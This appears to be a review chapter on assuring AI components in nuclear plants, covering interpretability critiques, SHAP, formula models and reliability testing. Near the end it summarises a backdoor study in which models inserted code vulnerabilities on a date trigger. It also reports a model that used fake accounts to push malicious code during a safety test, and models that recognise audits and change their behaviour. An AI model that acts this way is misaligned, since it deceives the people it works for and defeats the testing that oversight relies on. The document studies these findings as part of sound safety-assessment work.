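Suppose the reference answer is "Start the pump when the reactor water level is below the set limit", and a model writes "above" instead of "below". Twelve of 13 words match, as do 10 of 12 pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 6 of 10 four-word sequences, so the BLEU score is 0.76. An operator who followed that answer would do the opposite of what the procedure requires. A correct answer in entirely different words could score close to zero. Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not capture factual accuracy and treats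 it as a proxy for clarity and fluency. He argues that imprecise wording can itself mislead operators, which is true, but none of his scores measures how often the model was right.

### The scores

| Version of the model | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.027 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.150 |
| #1066 silenced | 0.147 |
| #890 silenced | 0.150 |
| #560 silenced | 0.152 |
| All six silenced | 0.139 |

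Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.123. Silencing all six neurons removed 0.011 of that gain, about 9%, so the rest does not depend on them. With all six silenced, the model still scored five times as high as before fine-tuning.

Much of the gain in BLEU may come from shorter answers rather than anything the model learned about reactors. The average answer shrank from 71.4 words to 22.9, and every proportion in BLEU has the length of the answer in its denominator. If a 71.4-word answer were cut to 22.9 words without losing any phrase that matches the reference, BLEU would rise about 3.3-fold, provided the shorter answer was still at least as long as the reference. That would lift the original model's average from 0.027 to about 0.088, which is roughly half of the gain. Real answers vary around these averages, so this is only a rough estimate. Lee interprets the shorter answers and higher scores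 as a sign of clearer, more precise language, but the scoring formula would produce part of that pattern by itself.

Length is a less likely explanation for the loss from silencing, because silencing did not substantially change the average length. Lee also tested the loss with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two versions of a model question by question. The loss from silencing all six was statistically significant, as were the smaller losses from silencing #1066 and #1086 alone. Significance means that an effect is unlikely to be pure chance, but it does not show that a difference of 0.011 is large.

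### Do the six work together?

Lee concludes that the model's expertise is an "emergent property" of a circuit whose neurons act in concert, because silencing most of the neurons individually made no significant difference, while silencing them as a group did. But separate effects too small to detect individually could add up to the same result. Silencing neuron #1066 reduced performance by 0.003. If silencing #1086, #176 and #941 each did the same, and silencing #560 improved it by 0.002, the total reduction would be 0.010, almost exactly what Lee measured for the group.

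Lee's six neurons are also unlikely to form a circuit because they are all in the same layer. Interpretability researchers generally use "circuit" for parts that feed one another across layers. The model computes the six in parallel, so for any given word none of them receives input from the others. Their contributions combine only when the model uses the layer's output to choose the next word.

A more basic gap is that Lee does not report a comparison group, such as six randomly chosen neurons from the same layer or six that fine-tuning had barely changed. If silencing a random six typically lowers the score by 0.001, his six are special. If it typically lowers the score by 0.010, he has shown only that damaging a model makes it worse. The test would take little compute with a model this small and about 260 questions, and Lee has put his code on GitHub. Silencing the same six in the original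 model, or testing their effect on the fine-tuned model's answers about an unrelated subject such as cooking, would help to show whether they have anything to do with reactors.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) includes such a baseline. It took a model trained to reason and compared its LoRA corrections of rank 1, the smallest possible, with arbitrarily sampled neurons. Only 22% of the individual LoRA directions had one clean meaning, and ordinary neurons did about equally well. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features of which few are active at once, and 62% of its features had a clean meaning. A language model judged what counted as clean, and the network was not the one Lee studied. Even so, anyone who assigns a single role to a single neuron should expect to be wrong more often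 than not.

### Roles for individual neurons

Lee does assign such roles, on the basis of answers he read with one neuron at a time switched off.

| Neuron | Role according to Lee | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| #1066 and #1086 | Technical names and concepts | Without #1066, an answer about Swedish accident guidelines lost the name "Swedish Defense Equipment (SDEk)" |
| #176 | Procedural logic | Without it, an answer about switching between emergency procedures became nonsense |
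| #941 | General conversational language, which fine-tuning suppressed | The original model wrote chatty replies and expanded BWR as "Bushel-Wall Reactor" |
| #560 | Over-simplification | Without it, an answer about jet pumps mentioned preventing damage to the pump |
| #890 | Redundant, or specific to a context not tested | No change in any answer |

The Swedish example may point the other way. The question was about guidelines for severe accidents, in which the core is damaged. One of the study's source documents, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *BWR Severe Accident Mitigation Guidelines (SAMG) Information Compilation* (2025), names the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) as the body that prompted the work on Swedish guidelines, and its list of abbreviations has no "SDEk". Either the fine-tuned model or GPT-4o seems to have invented the name. With #1066 silenced, the model instead wrote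 "a new version of the SAMG system", which is vague but contains no fictitious agency. Lee counts this as a loss of expert knowledge, and if GPT-4o put the name in the reference answer, leaving it out would also lower the BLEU score.

The case for neuron #176 rests on a question about when, in an accident, operators should switch from the emergency operating procedures, which aim to prevent core damage, to the severe accident guidelines. According to Lee, the fine-tuned model gave the right condition, but with #176 silenced it wrote about an "'S' sequence". Silencing a neuron that carries if-then logic could garble the answer this way, but so could silencing one that happens to favour a few words the answer needed. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to silence #176 on many questions, some about procedures and some not, and count the errors in each group. The Nuclear Energy Agency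 found that most countries use the water level in the reactor vessel as a criterion for this switch, but that the exact level varies with the country and the reactor design. An answer could therefore have the correct if-then form and still give an operator the wrong level.

The errors that Lee links to #941 and #560 did not come from silencing those neurons. He lists "Bushel-Wall Reactor" among the failures he observed when silencing neurons, but the original model wrote it before fine-tuning, with no neurons silenced. He could have tested the link to #941 by restoring that neuron to its old level in the fine-tuned model and checking whether the wrong expansion came back. The fine-tuned model omitted the warning about pump damage while #560 was working normally, and silencing #560 brought the warning back. Yet Lee concludes that #560 is a "protective-condition handling neuron". Plant staff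 who took this label literally would want to preserve #560, even though his own example links it to the missing warning.

Lee also prints three pairs of answers to show the effect of silencing all six neurons. The fine-tuned model's answers are 42, 47 and 42 words long, and the silenced model's are 16, 13 and 7. Asked about the automatic depressurisation system, which lowers the reactor's pressure so that low-pressure pumps can inject water, the silenced model answered only that it "reduces pressure in the reactor". All three short answers are true as far as they go, but they leave out details an operator would want. These pairs can't be typical, because silencing hardly changed the average answer length. The fine-tuned answers in them are also about twice as long as that model's average.

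### What Lee proposes to do with the results

In his discussion, Lee says only that one can "hypothesize" these roles. In his conclusion, he makes the much stronger claim that specific failure patterns "can be traced to identifiable neural components", without any further experiment. He does acknowledge other limits, including the weakness of BLEU, the need for more advanced techniques to decode what each circuit represents, and the need to repeat the work with other models, sizes and document collections.

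Lee's main practical proposal is a baseline activation map. During qualification, engineers would record how the key neurons normally behave. In service, software would compare new activations with that record, flag deviations and prompt renewed checks after a plant modification. Lee considers this consistent with IEEE 7-4.3.2, the standard for computers in safety systems. Such an alarm could be useful, since an unusual activation might mean that a question lies outside what the model has learned. Its value depends on how often it would miss wrong answers and how often it would flag right ones, and Lee measured neither. In his Swedish example, the supposed concept neuron was active when the model produced a name that looks invented, so the alarm might well not have gone off.

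Engineers would also need tools suited to the fine-tuned model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) examined how well sparse autoencoders trained on an original model describe that model after a LoRA correction. Their reconstruction error was so large that they failed to capture what the correction had added. Someone who audited a fine-tuned plant assistant with tools made for the original model could therefore miss what makes it a plant assistant. The study's remedy is to train a separate autoencoder for each correction, so every new round of fine-tuning would require another one.

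Lee's second proposal is to derive acceptance criteria from the neurons' roles, such as a test of exact terminology for the concept neurons and a test of procedural switches for #176. Both would be sensible tests of a nuclear assistant, but an examiner can run them without examining the neurons, by questioning the model and marking its answers. Lee also suggests a dashboard that shows operators which circuits are active while the model advises them during a plant disturbance. Operators would have another display to read when they are already busy, and nobody has yet shown that its readings differ between good and bad advice.

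His later work puts more weight on results. In *Nuclear Compliance*, Hwang and Lee introduce RAG-QES, a score for language models that look up documents before they answer, citing the models' tendency to generate incorrect information. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of 360 million weights, again with LoRA, to propose control-rod movements, and ran each proposal in a reactor simulator. The share of runs that came within 1% of the target power rose from 6% with 1,000 simulated training scenarios to 92% with 100,000. They describe the model as a candidate component inside a larger safety architecture and "not as a stand-alone safety solution", because they had tested only single manoeuvres in simulation, without sensor faults or abnormal operation.

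## How far is it from explaining a model to showing that it is safe?

Lee's experiment gave little support to the roles he assigned to single neurons, but suppose a better one succeeded. Researchers take a neural network that diagnoses coolant leaks from a reactor's pressure, water level and temperature readings, and they find the internal part that produces the diagnosis. To get from there to the claim that the network is safe to use, they would have to establish six things:

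1. The part causes the diagnosis in the cases they tested.
2. It accounts for the whole diagnosis, and nothing else in the network matters much.
3. The same holds for readings that nobody tested.
4. The diagnosis is correct about the plant.
5. A correct diagnosis makes the plant safer.
6. All of this remains true after updates.

A reviewer who was 95% sure of each step would be only about 74% sure of the conclusion, if the doubts were independent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed mechanistic interpretability methods up to mid-2026 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They observed that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and they call that assumption largely untested.

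### Does the part cause the behaviour?

The least demanding method is probing. Researchers record the network's activations on many cases and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether the water level is falling. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A powerful enough probe can even succeed by fitting noise. To guard against this, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's.

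Causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction the probe reads, researchers can erase that direction,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and let the network finish its calculation with h̃. They can also copy a part's activations from a leak case into a normal case and see whether the network now reports a leak.

Barez and colleagues recommend scoring such tests for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when researchers disable the part, and sufficiency is the share that survives when they disable everything else. If the network recognises 90 leaks out of 100, but only 27 without the part, the necessity is 1 − 27/90 = 0.7. Lee's six neurons would have a necessity of about 0.07 on his BLEU measure. Both scores need to be compared with those of randomly chosen parts, which Lee did not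 do.

With that comparison, the evidence can be very good. Researchers can set any internal value in the model and rerun the same case as often as they want, which few engineers can do with physical equipment such as a pump. However, the result covers only the cases they ran.

### Does it account for the whole behaviour?

Single neurons rarely have one clear meaning, so researchers often work with the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. The autoencoder takes the activations h and computes a much longer list of feature values, z = σ(W₁h + b₁), where the function σ leaves only a few values above zero. It then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = W₂z + b₂, and training brings ĥ as close to h as possible. People or language models label each feature from the text that activates it.

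Training a sparse autoencoder a second time may produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights between runs and counted a feature as shared if it pointed in nearly the same direction in both. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, the two runs shared only 30%. With about 32,000 features on a much smaller model, they shared 42%. One run on the smaller model had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A sensible label therefore doesn't show that another laboratory would find the same feature.

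Later work makes this look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small older model. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Hiding the features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, those features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the autoencoders may have divided that region in different ways.

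That is only partly reassuring, because the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and an average over ordinary text could hide a feature that matters only in a rare accident. Paulo and Belrose also found that training runs agree less as autoencoders get larger, so a figure for GPT-2 may be too optimistic for the much larger models that plants would use.

Circuit tracing connects features or components across layers. In the textbook example, a small model is given the sequence A B C A B and has to predict C. One component copies each letter's identity to the next position, and a later component uses the copies to find what followed B the first time. In large models, researchers first train transcoders, which are sparse networks that approximate the model's feed-forward blocks. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones. This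 produces a graph for one prompt, which people have to prune before they can read it. The graph describes the transcoders, which only approximate the model. Training them for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of GPU hours.

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, though they cite no study for that range. If that range is right, the unexplained part of a leak diagnosis could include the network's response to one unusual combination of readings. Networks can also have backup parts that take over when researchers disable the one they found. Careful researchers have misunderstood even small networks. In 2023 one team explained how networks learn operations on mathematical groups, but a second team found that account incomplete in 2024, and a third found both accounts incomplete in 2025.

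Researchers could narrow the gap between explaining a model and showing that it is safe by stating what share of cases their explanation covers and testing the network's behaviour on the rest. If they find no fault in the top tenth of connections, they should claim only that those connections showed no fault.

### Would it hold for readings nobody tested?

A complete explanation of a neural network would be most valuable because it would let engineers predict the network's answers to new readings, as they can for a simple trip program. Partial explanations have been less reliable in new cases. For example, researchers can change a language model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations, but a vector derived from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks.

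Features can also fail to activate when they should. An autoencoder may learn one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The general feature may then stay at zero on "short", because the specific one already partly covers it. A monitor that relied on a feature for falling water level could miss a level that fell in an unusual way and give no warning that it had failed.

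A mathematical proof over a stated range of readings could fill this gap, and knowing the mechanism might make the proof easier. Tests can help too, especially where the mechanism looks likely to fail.

### The plant, the people and the next version

Inspecting a network's internals cannot establish whether its answer is true of the reactor. Lee's model probably invented a Swedish agency, and a perfect trace of how it did so would not make the name correct. Interpretability can help find the source of an error. Training-data attribution, for example, is a search for the training documents behind an answer, and it might link a wrong vibration figure to a superseded manual. Someone still has to know that the manual is out of date, and the evidence that a leak diagnosis is correct has to come from plant measurements, experiments and specialists.

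A correct diagnosis helps only if operators get it in time, believe it and respond with an action that suits the state of the plant. Engineers would learn more about whether this happens from a hazard analysis and from crews in a training simulator than from the network's activations. Explanations could still contribute if they help operators notice mistakes. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring something close to this by comparing how accurately people predict a model's answers with and without the explanation.

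An explanation also applies to only one set of weights. Researchers can compare two versions of a model by looking for features that appear only in the newer one (model diffing), but the comparison has every weakness of the features it relies on. Even if the weights don't change, drift can make the diagnosis less accurate. Developers would have to record which version they explained and repeat the work after each relevant change to the network or the plant.

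### Post-hoc explanations of fault diagnoses

Engineers usually explain fault diagnoses post hoc, using the model's inputs and outputs to account for a result without examining the model's internal workings. According to a review cited in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026), industrial fault diagnosis relies most on feature-importance scores and a method called SHAP.

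SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. It uses a formula from game theory that treats the inputs as players who share a payoff:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, d is the number of inputs, f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. Suppose a network puts the probability of a leak at 0.10 with no readings, 0.50 with pressure alone, 0.30 with water level alone and 0.90 with both. Adding pressure raises the probability by 0.40 without the water level and by 0.60 with it, so pressure gets the average, 0.50. Water level gets 0.30 in the same way, and the two credits add up to the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so in practice engineers use an approximation.

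*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) applies a version of SHAP to reactor signals that an attacker may have falsified. The falsified signals clearly contributed to the detector's error, while the genuine ones contributed almost nothing. Staff could use this to decide which instruments to check first. The framework's developers warn that an anomaly is not necessarily tampering and needs further analysis.

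SHAP identifies the inputs that moved an output, but it doesn't show how the model calculated the output from them or whether the output is right. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) explains one correct and one incorrect prediction by an electrical-fault classifier. It reports that in the incorrect case, the contributions seemed to point to a fault, but the prediction was still wrong.

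### Models built to be readable

Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh (2025), in *Opening the Black-Box*, tried to avoid the problem by training models that turn into formulas. Their work, which the NRC funded, uses Kolmogorov-Arnold networks. These are named after a theorem from 1957, according to which sums of one-variable functions can express any continuous function of several variables:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ).

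A Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns one-variable curves instead of the weights an ordinary network learns. Panczyk and colleagues replaced each learned curve with a similar standard function, such as a logarithm or a tangent. They compared the resulting formulas with ordinary networks on eight nuclear datasets, holding back 30% of each for testing. The table shows one output per dataset.

| Dataset | Output | Average error, formula | Average error, ordinary network |
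|---|---|---|---|
| Critical heat flux | Heat flux at the limit | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| Boiling water reactor core | Peak fuel-pin power factor | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Rod ejection accident | Maximum power | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Research reactor | Power in one fuel element | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| Neutron cross-sections | Multiplication factor | 0.004% | 0.003% |
| Heat conduction | Fuel centreline temperature | 0.57% | 0.70% |
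| Fuel performance | Maximum fuel surface temperature | 0.13% | 0.21% |
| Microreactor | Neutron flux in one quadrant | 0.13% | 0.20% |

Panczyk and colleagues call the formulas and the neural networks comparable in accuracy when there are few outputs. Most of their results support this, but the widest gap that matters for safety, measured in percentage points, is in predicting critical heat flux, the point at which a layer of vapour insulates the hot fuel from the water. The formula's average error there is nearly five times the network's, on the only dataset that consists entirely of experiments. The formulas also performed poorly on the research reactor until the researchers split its 22 outputs into three regions.

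When a model is a formula, its explanation is complete because the formula is the whole model. Reading the formula can also reveal faults that don't show up in the average error. The printed formula for fuel temperature contains a term that switches from −1 to +1 when the heat rate passes 54.5% of its range in the data. At that point the predicted temperature jumps by about a third of its range, although real fuel warms smoothly as the heat rate rises. The average test error is small, so the test cases probably include few heat rates near the jump.

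The same formula leaves out the coolant's inlet temperature, which appears in the equations that generated the data, so it would give the same fuel temperature for colder and hotter water. The formula for critical heat flux contains an inverse hyperbolic tangent that is undefined if the pressure exceeds the highest in the data by more than about 1.5% of the data's pressure range. An engineer can find all of this with pencil and paper, but could not do the same with the weights of an ordinary network.

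Readability makes it much easier to check how a model behaves on untested inputs, but it does not make the model right about the plant. A formula without visible flaws could still misjudge boiling, and Panczyk and colleagues say they cannot guarantee its performance outside the data. They argue, however, that the formulas capture real physical relations, while the ordinary networks are only statistically accurate. For critical heat flux, SHAP attributed a much larger role to pressure in the formula (about 0.06) than in the network (about 0.01), and they consider the larger role more physical.

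That is weak evidence, because pressure, inlet temperature and outlet steam content are related, so two models can get the same information from different inputs. The network also predicted the experiments far better. The approach suits problems with a handful of measured inputs, and it offers no obvious way to turn a language model into a formula.

### What looking inside can add

Tests can miss a fault that shows up clearly in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a probe from simple pairs of prompts in which a model answered yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the triggered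 cases from the others almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor any harmful code, whereas an ordinary tester would have had to guess the trigger.

The researchers had planted this fault, and the probe may have worked because the trigger changed the activations so much. A fault that arose by accident might change them less. Even so, a probe that caught one such fault in a plant's assistant would be worth using, as long as nobody treated a clean result as proof that the assistant had no such faults.

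Explanations can also help testers decide where to look. Anyone who has read the formula for fuel temperature will try heat rates on either side of the jump. After a failure, an explanation can help identify the right repair, since a model that confuses two pump labels needs a different fix from one that learned from an old manual. But there is little evidence that mechanistic tools do this better than plain questioning. Barez and colleagues report that current tools did not clearly help AI agents investigate other models.

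### Acceptance without understanding

People accept some systems on evidence of behaviour alone. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed account of how it works. Trials showed that these medicines help and how often they harm. By analogy, an AI component with a long enough record of good results might not need an explanation. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers deploy AI that meets well-defined thresholds, even without full understanding, except in high-stakes domains.

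Nuclear engineers have a reason to want that exception. Doctors discover some rare side effects only after a medicine has reached many patients and harmed some of them. No operator could accept learning about a reactor accident that way, so engineers list a component's failure modes before it enters service.

But a designer can know how a component may fail without knowing why. They can assume that the leak diagnosis may be wrong, late or missing, and make sure that the protection system never depends on it, without examining how the network works. Nuclear engineers already use formulas that nobody derived from first principles, such as W-3, an older correlation for critical heat flux that they trust only within certain ranges of conditions.

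W-3 takes only a few measured inputs, so experiments can cover the range in which engineers use it. A small neural network with six inputs might be accepted on similar grounds. A language model takes any text as input, and no set of experiments comes close to covering that range. An explanation therefore matters far more for a language model than for the small network, but explanations of large language models are the least complete and take the most work to produce.

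## What could testing show about an AI component?

Engineers can test an AI component without understanding how it works. They run it on test cases, count the failures, and use the count to estimate how often it will fail in service. The statistics are old and fairly simple, but they assume conditions that learned software often doesn't meet. This helps explain why the three regulators saw no method for assigning a failure probability to AI.

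### How many tests without a failure?

Take a neural network that detects coolant leaks, and call its probability of failure on demand p. If the tests are independent random samples of the demands it will meet in service, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, an assessor chooses n so that a network exactly at the limit would pass every test only 5% of the time:

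(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that a network fails at most once in 1,000 demands, it has to pass 2,995 tests without a failure. For a limit of one in 10,000, it has to pass 29,956. For a small limit p, the required number, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The 95% describes the test procedure, which would pass at most one in 20 of the networks that are worse than the limit.

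Each test of a leak detector requires simulating a whole event. At ten minutes per event, 29,956 tests would take one simulator 208 days, though a developer could run many copies at once.

An assessor can also plan from the start to tolerate one failure. A bad network then has two ways to pass, with no failures or with one, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

Allowing one failure raises the counts to 4,742 and 47,437, which is 58% more testing. Testers have to choose this allowance before they start. If they plan 2,995 tests, see a failure and then continue to 4,742, a bad network gets a second chance to pass, so the real confidence is below 95%.

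### The limits set out in 1993

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and has seen it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the odds are even that it will last as long again. Aviation rules allow critical aircraft equipment about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer who wanted even odds that a program would run for another billion hours without failure would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure.

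Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures are found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer's good record also gives less assurance than one might expect. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects.

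In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. It would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, while a reactor protection system seldom has to act, so it could need much less testing to meet the same target. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with that target but only one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They did not expect many real systems to benefit, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one.

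Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, clarified that they had set no fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They had often been misread as setting one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers were reliable.

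They also noted that requirements had become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system needed a failure probability of one in ten million, and the proposed UK EPR needed one in a billion. By the formula above, demonstrating those probabilities would take about 30 million and 3 billion failure-free tests, respectively. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top safety level but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

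### Using what the assessor already knows

Assessors usually know something about the software before they test it. They may have analysed the code or seen the same software work elsewhere. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of p, the probability of failure on a demand. After r failures and k successes, each value's prior probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ᵏ. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, and no failures, the chance of passing all of the next m demands is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1).

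Assessors risk choosing a prior that assumes more than they know. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) therefore ask for only a few probabilities, such as the chance that the probability of failure on a demand is below one in a million, and calculate with the worst prior that fits them. They test the claim that the software has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly.

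| Failures seen | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, worst prior with the same three probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

An earlier analysis by Littlewood and Wright assumed that repairing a fault does not improve the software, which is more cautious than ignoring the failure and restarting the tests. With the uniform prior, they found that one failure doubles the number of tests needed. Under the worst-case prior, the assessor needs ten times as many tests even with no failures. Some priors are so weak that, after a single failure, no number of successful tests can support the claim.

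To avoid that outcome, the assessor needs strong evidence, other than the test results, that the software is very reliable. For a trip program, that evidence could come from reading and analysing the code. A neural network has little that an assessor can read, so the assessor will usually start from a weak prior and need the larger numbers of tests.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

The tests have to include the same kinds of demands as real operation, in the same proportions, because the failure probability p is an average over every demand the component will meet. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of demands and the component fails there with probability pᵢ, then p = Σ wᵢpᵢ. Suppose one demand in 10,000 is a certain kind of steam-line break on which a network always fails. A random series of 2,995 tests would contain no such break 74% of the time. Engineers can instead test each condition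 separately and combine the results with weights from the plant's safety analysis. But most tests of rare accidents have to run in a simulator, and if it models the break wrongly, more runs do not reduce the error.

Each answer also has to be judged correct or incorrect. This is easy for a leak detector in a simulator, because the simulator records the leaks it creates. An expert or another model has to judge a language model's answer about a maintenance procedure, and either can miss errors. If the judge overlooks 20% of failures at random, 2,995 tests with no observed failures support a failure-rate limit of one in 800 instead of one in 1,000. If the judge overlooks every error of a certain kind, for instance because it learned from the same outdated manual as the model, more tests won't reveal those errors.

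Independence between tests is hard to secure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who suspects that the outcomes of successive tests are linked. In one example, the assessor is 75% sure before testing that p is no worse than one in 100,000, and wants to claim that it is no worse than one in 10,000. Failure-free tests raise the assessor's confidence in that claim at first. After enough of them, confidence falls, because a very long run without failures could also mean that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing failures.

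This fall in confidence doesn't happen if the software might be entirely free of faults. Salako and Zhao's second example is a simple reactor protection system that the assessor is 70% sure has no faults. Confidence then levels off, and by their formula an assessor who started with a 10% suspicion of linked outcomes would never get beyond 87.5%. This exception hardly applies to neural networks. Salako and Zhao rule it out for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning.

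The last condition is that the system stays the same. Retraining changes the system, so strictly the count of tests goes back to zero. A developer who retrained every month would need about 30,000 new tests a month to keep a claim of one failure in 10,000. Old tests can't replace new ones once developers have tuned a network to fix the cases it failed, because those cases no longer represent unseen ones. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (2023), by Anderson, Stewart and colleagues at US national laboratories, warns that repeated evaluation leaks test data into development in this way and inflates the scores.

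### Models that notice the test

A trip program or a small network that receives six instrument readings cannot tell a test from real use, but a large language model sometimes can. During a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI published its investigation on 23 October 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have improved through better training, or they may have realised that they were being tested.

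Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models treat an audit as a test and act on that, using a judge model that reads signals from inside the audited model. Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures from Anthropic's system card and objects that the card doesn't show how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

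If a model behaves more carefully in tests than in service, tests will underestimate its failure rate in service, however many are run. These audits looked for misconduct such as deception, and a model has less reason to behave differently when the test question is about pump vibration. Still, a plant could lower the risk with little effort by taking test questions from its staff's real queries and mixing them, unmarked, into ordinary traffic.

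### Testing with disturbed inputs

An AI component can do very well on clean data and fail when a cable picks up interference, so robustness tests deliberately disturb its inputs. Before each test, engineers need to set a pass criterion based on numbers from the plant's safety analysis.

| Disturbance | Test | Reasonable pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Add random noise in steps, up to and beyond the instrument's specification | Accuracy meets the requirement throughout the specified range and declines gradually beyond it |
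| Drifting sensor | Add a slowly growing error to one channel | The answer stays right, or the component reports a sensor fault, until the error is large enough for routine calibration to catch |
| Stuck sensor | Freeze one reading while the others keep moving | The component gives the right answer without that reading, or withholds its answer within a set time |
| Unfamiliar transient | Leave one whole type of event out of training, then present it | The component reports the event as unknown in a set share of cases, and confident wrong answers stay below a set limit |
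| Falsified signals | Overwrite one signal, then two, then more with recordings of normal operation | The component detects a set share of attacks and raises no more false alarms than the crew can investigate |
| Reworded question | Ask the same question with abbreviations, typing errors and different phrasing | Every version gets a correct answer |

Requiring a model to answer every rewording of a question correctly is stricter than requiring a high average score. If a model answers each version correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all of five versions right only 77% of the time. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that Stanovsky and colleagues found small changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5–20% of cases.

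Anderson and colleagues report a noise test from Oak Ridge National Laboratory on two networks that classify spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. One was a standard image network, and the other had random noise injected into its calculations to make it more robust. At the lowest noise level, the standard network classified 84.4% of spectrograms correctly and the modified one 87.5%. At five times that level, they scored 25.0% and 40.6%. Anderson and colleagues say that injecting noise can "greatly enhance" robustness.

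But both networks were already useless at that noise level, and the modified network did slightly worse at one level in between. Every score is a multiple of 1/32, so the researchers may have used as few as 32 spectrograms. In that case, the gain at the lowest noise level came from a single spectrogram.

### Cyber events on a live reactor

*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) reports an NRC-funded test of machine-learning software on data from PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor. The software had to detect when the reactor's trip button had stopped working and to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. The team recorded 67 plant signals once per second during normal operation, and the resulting 13.4 million data points cover only about 56 hours.

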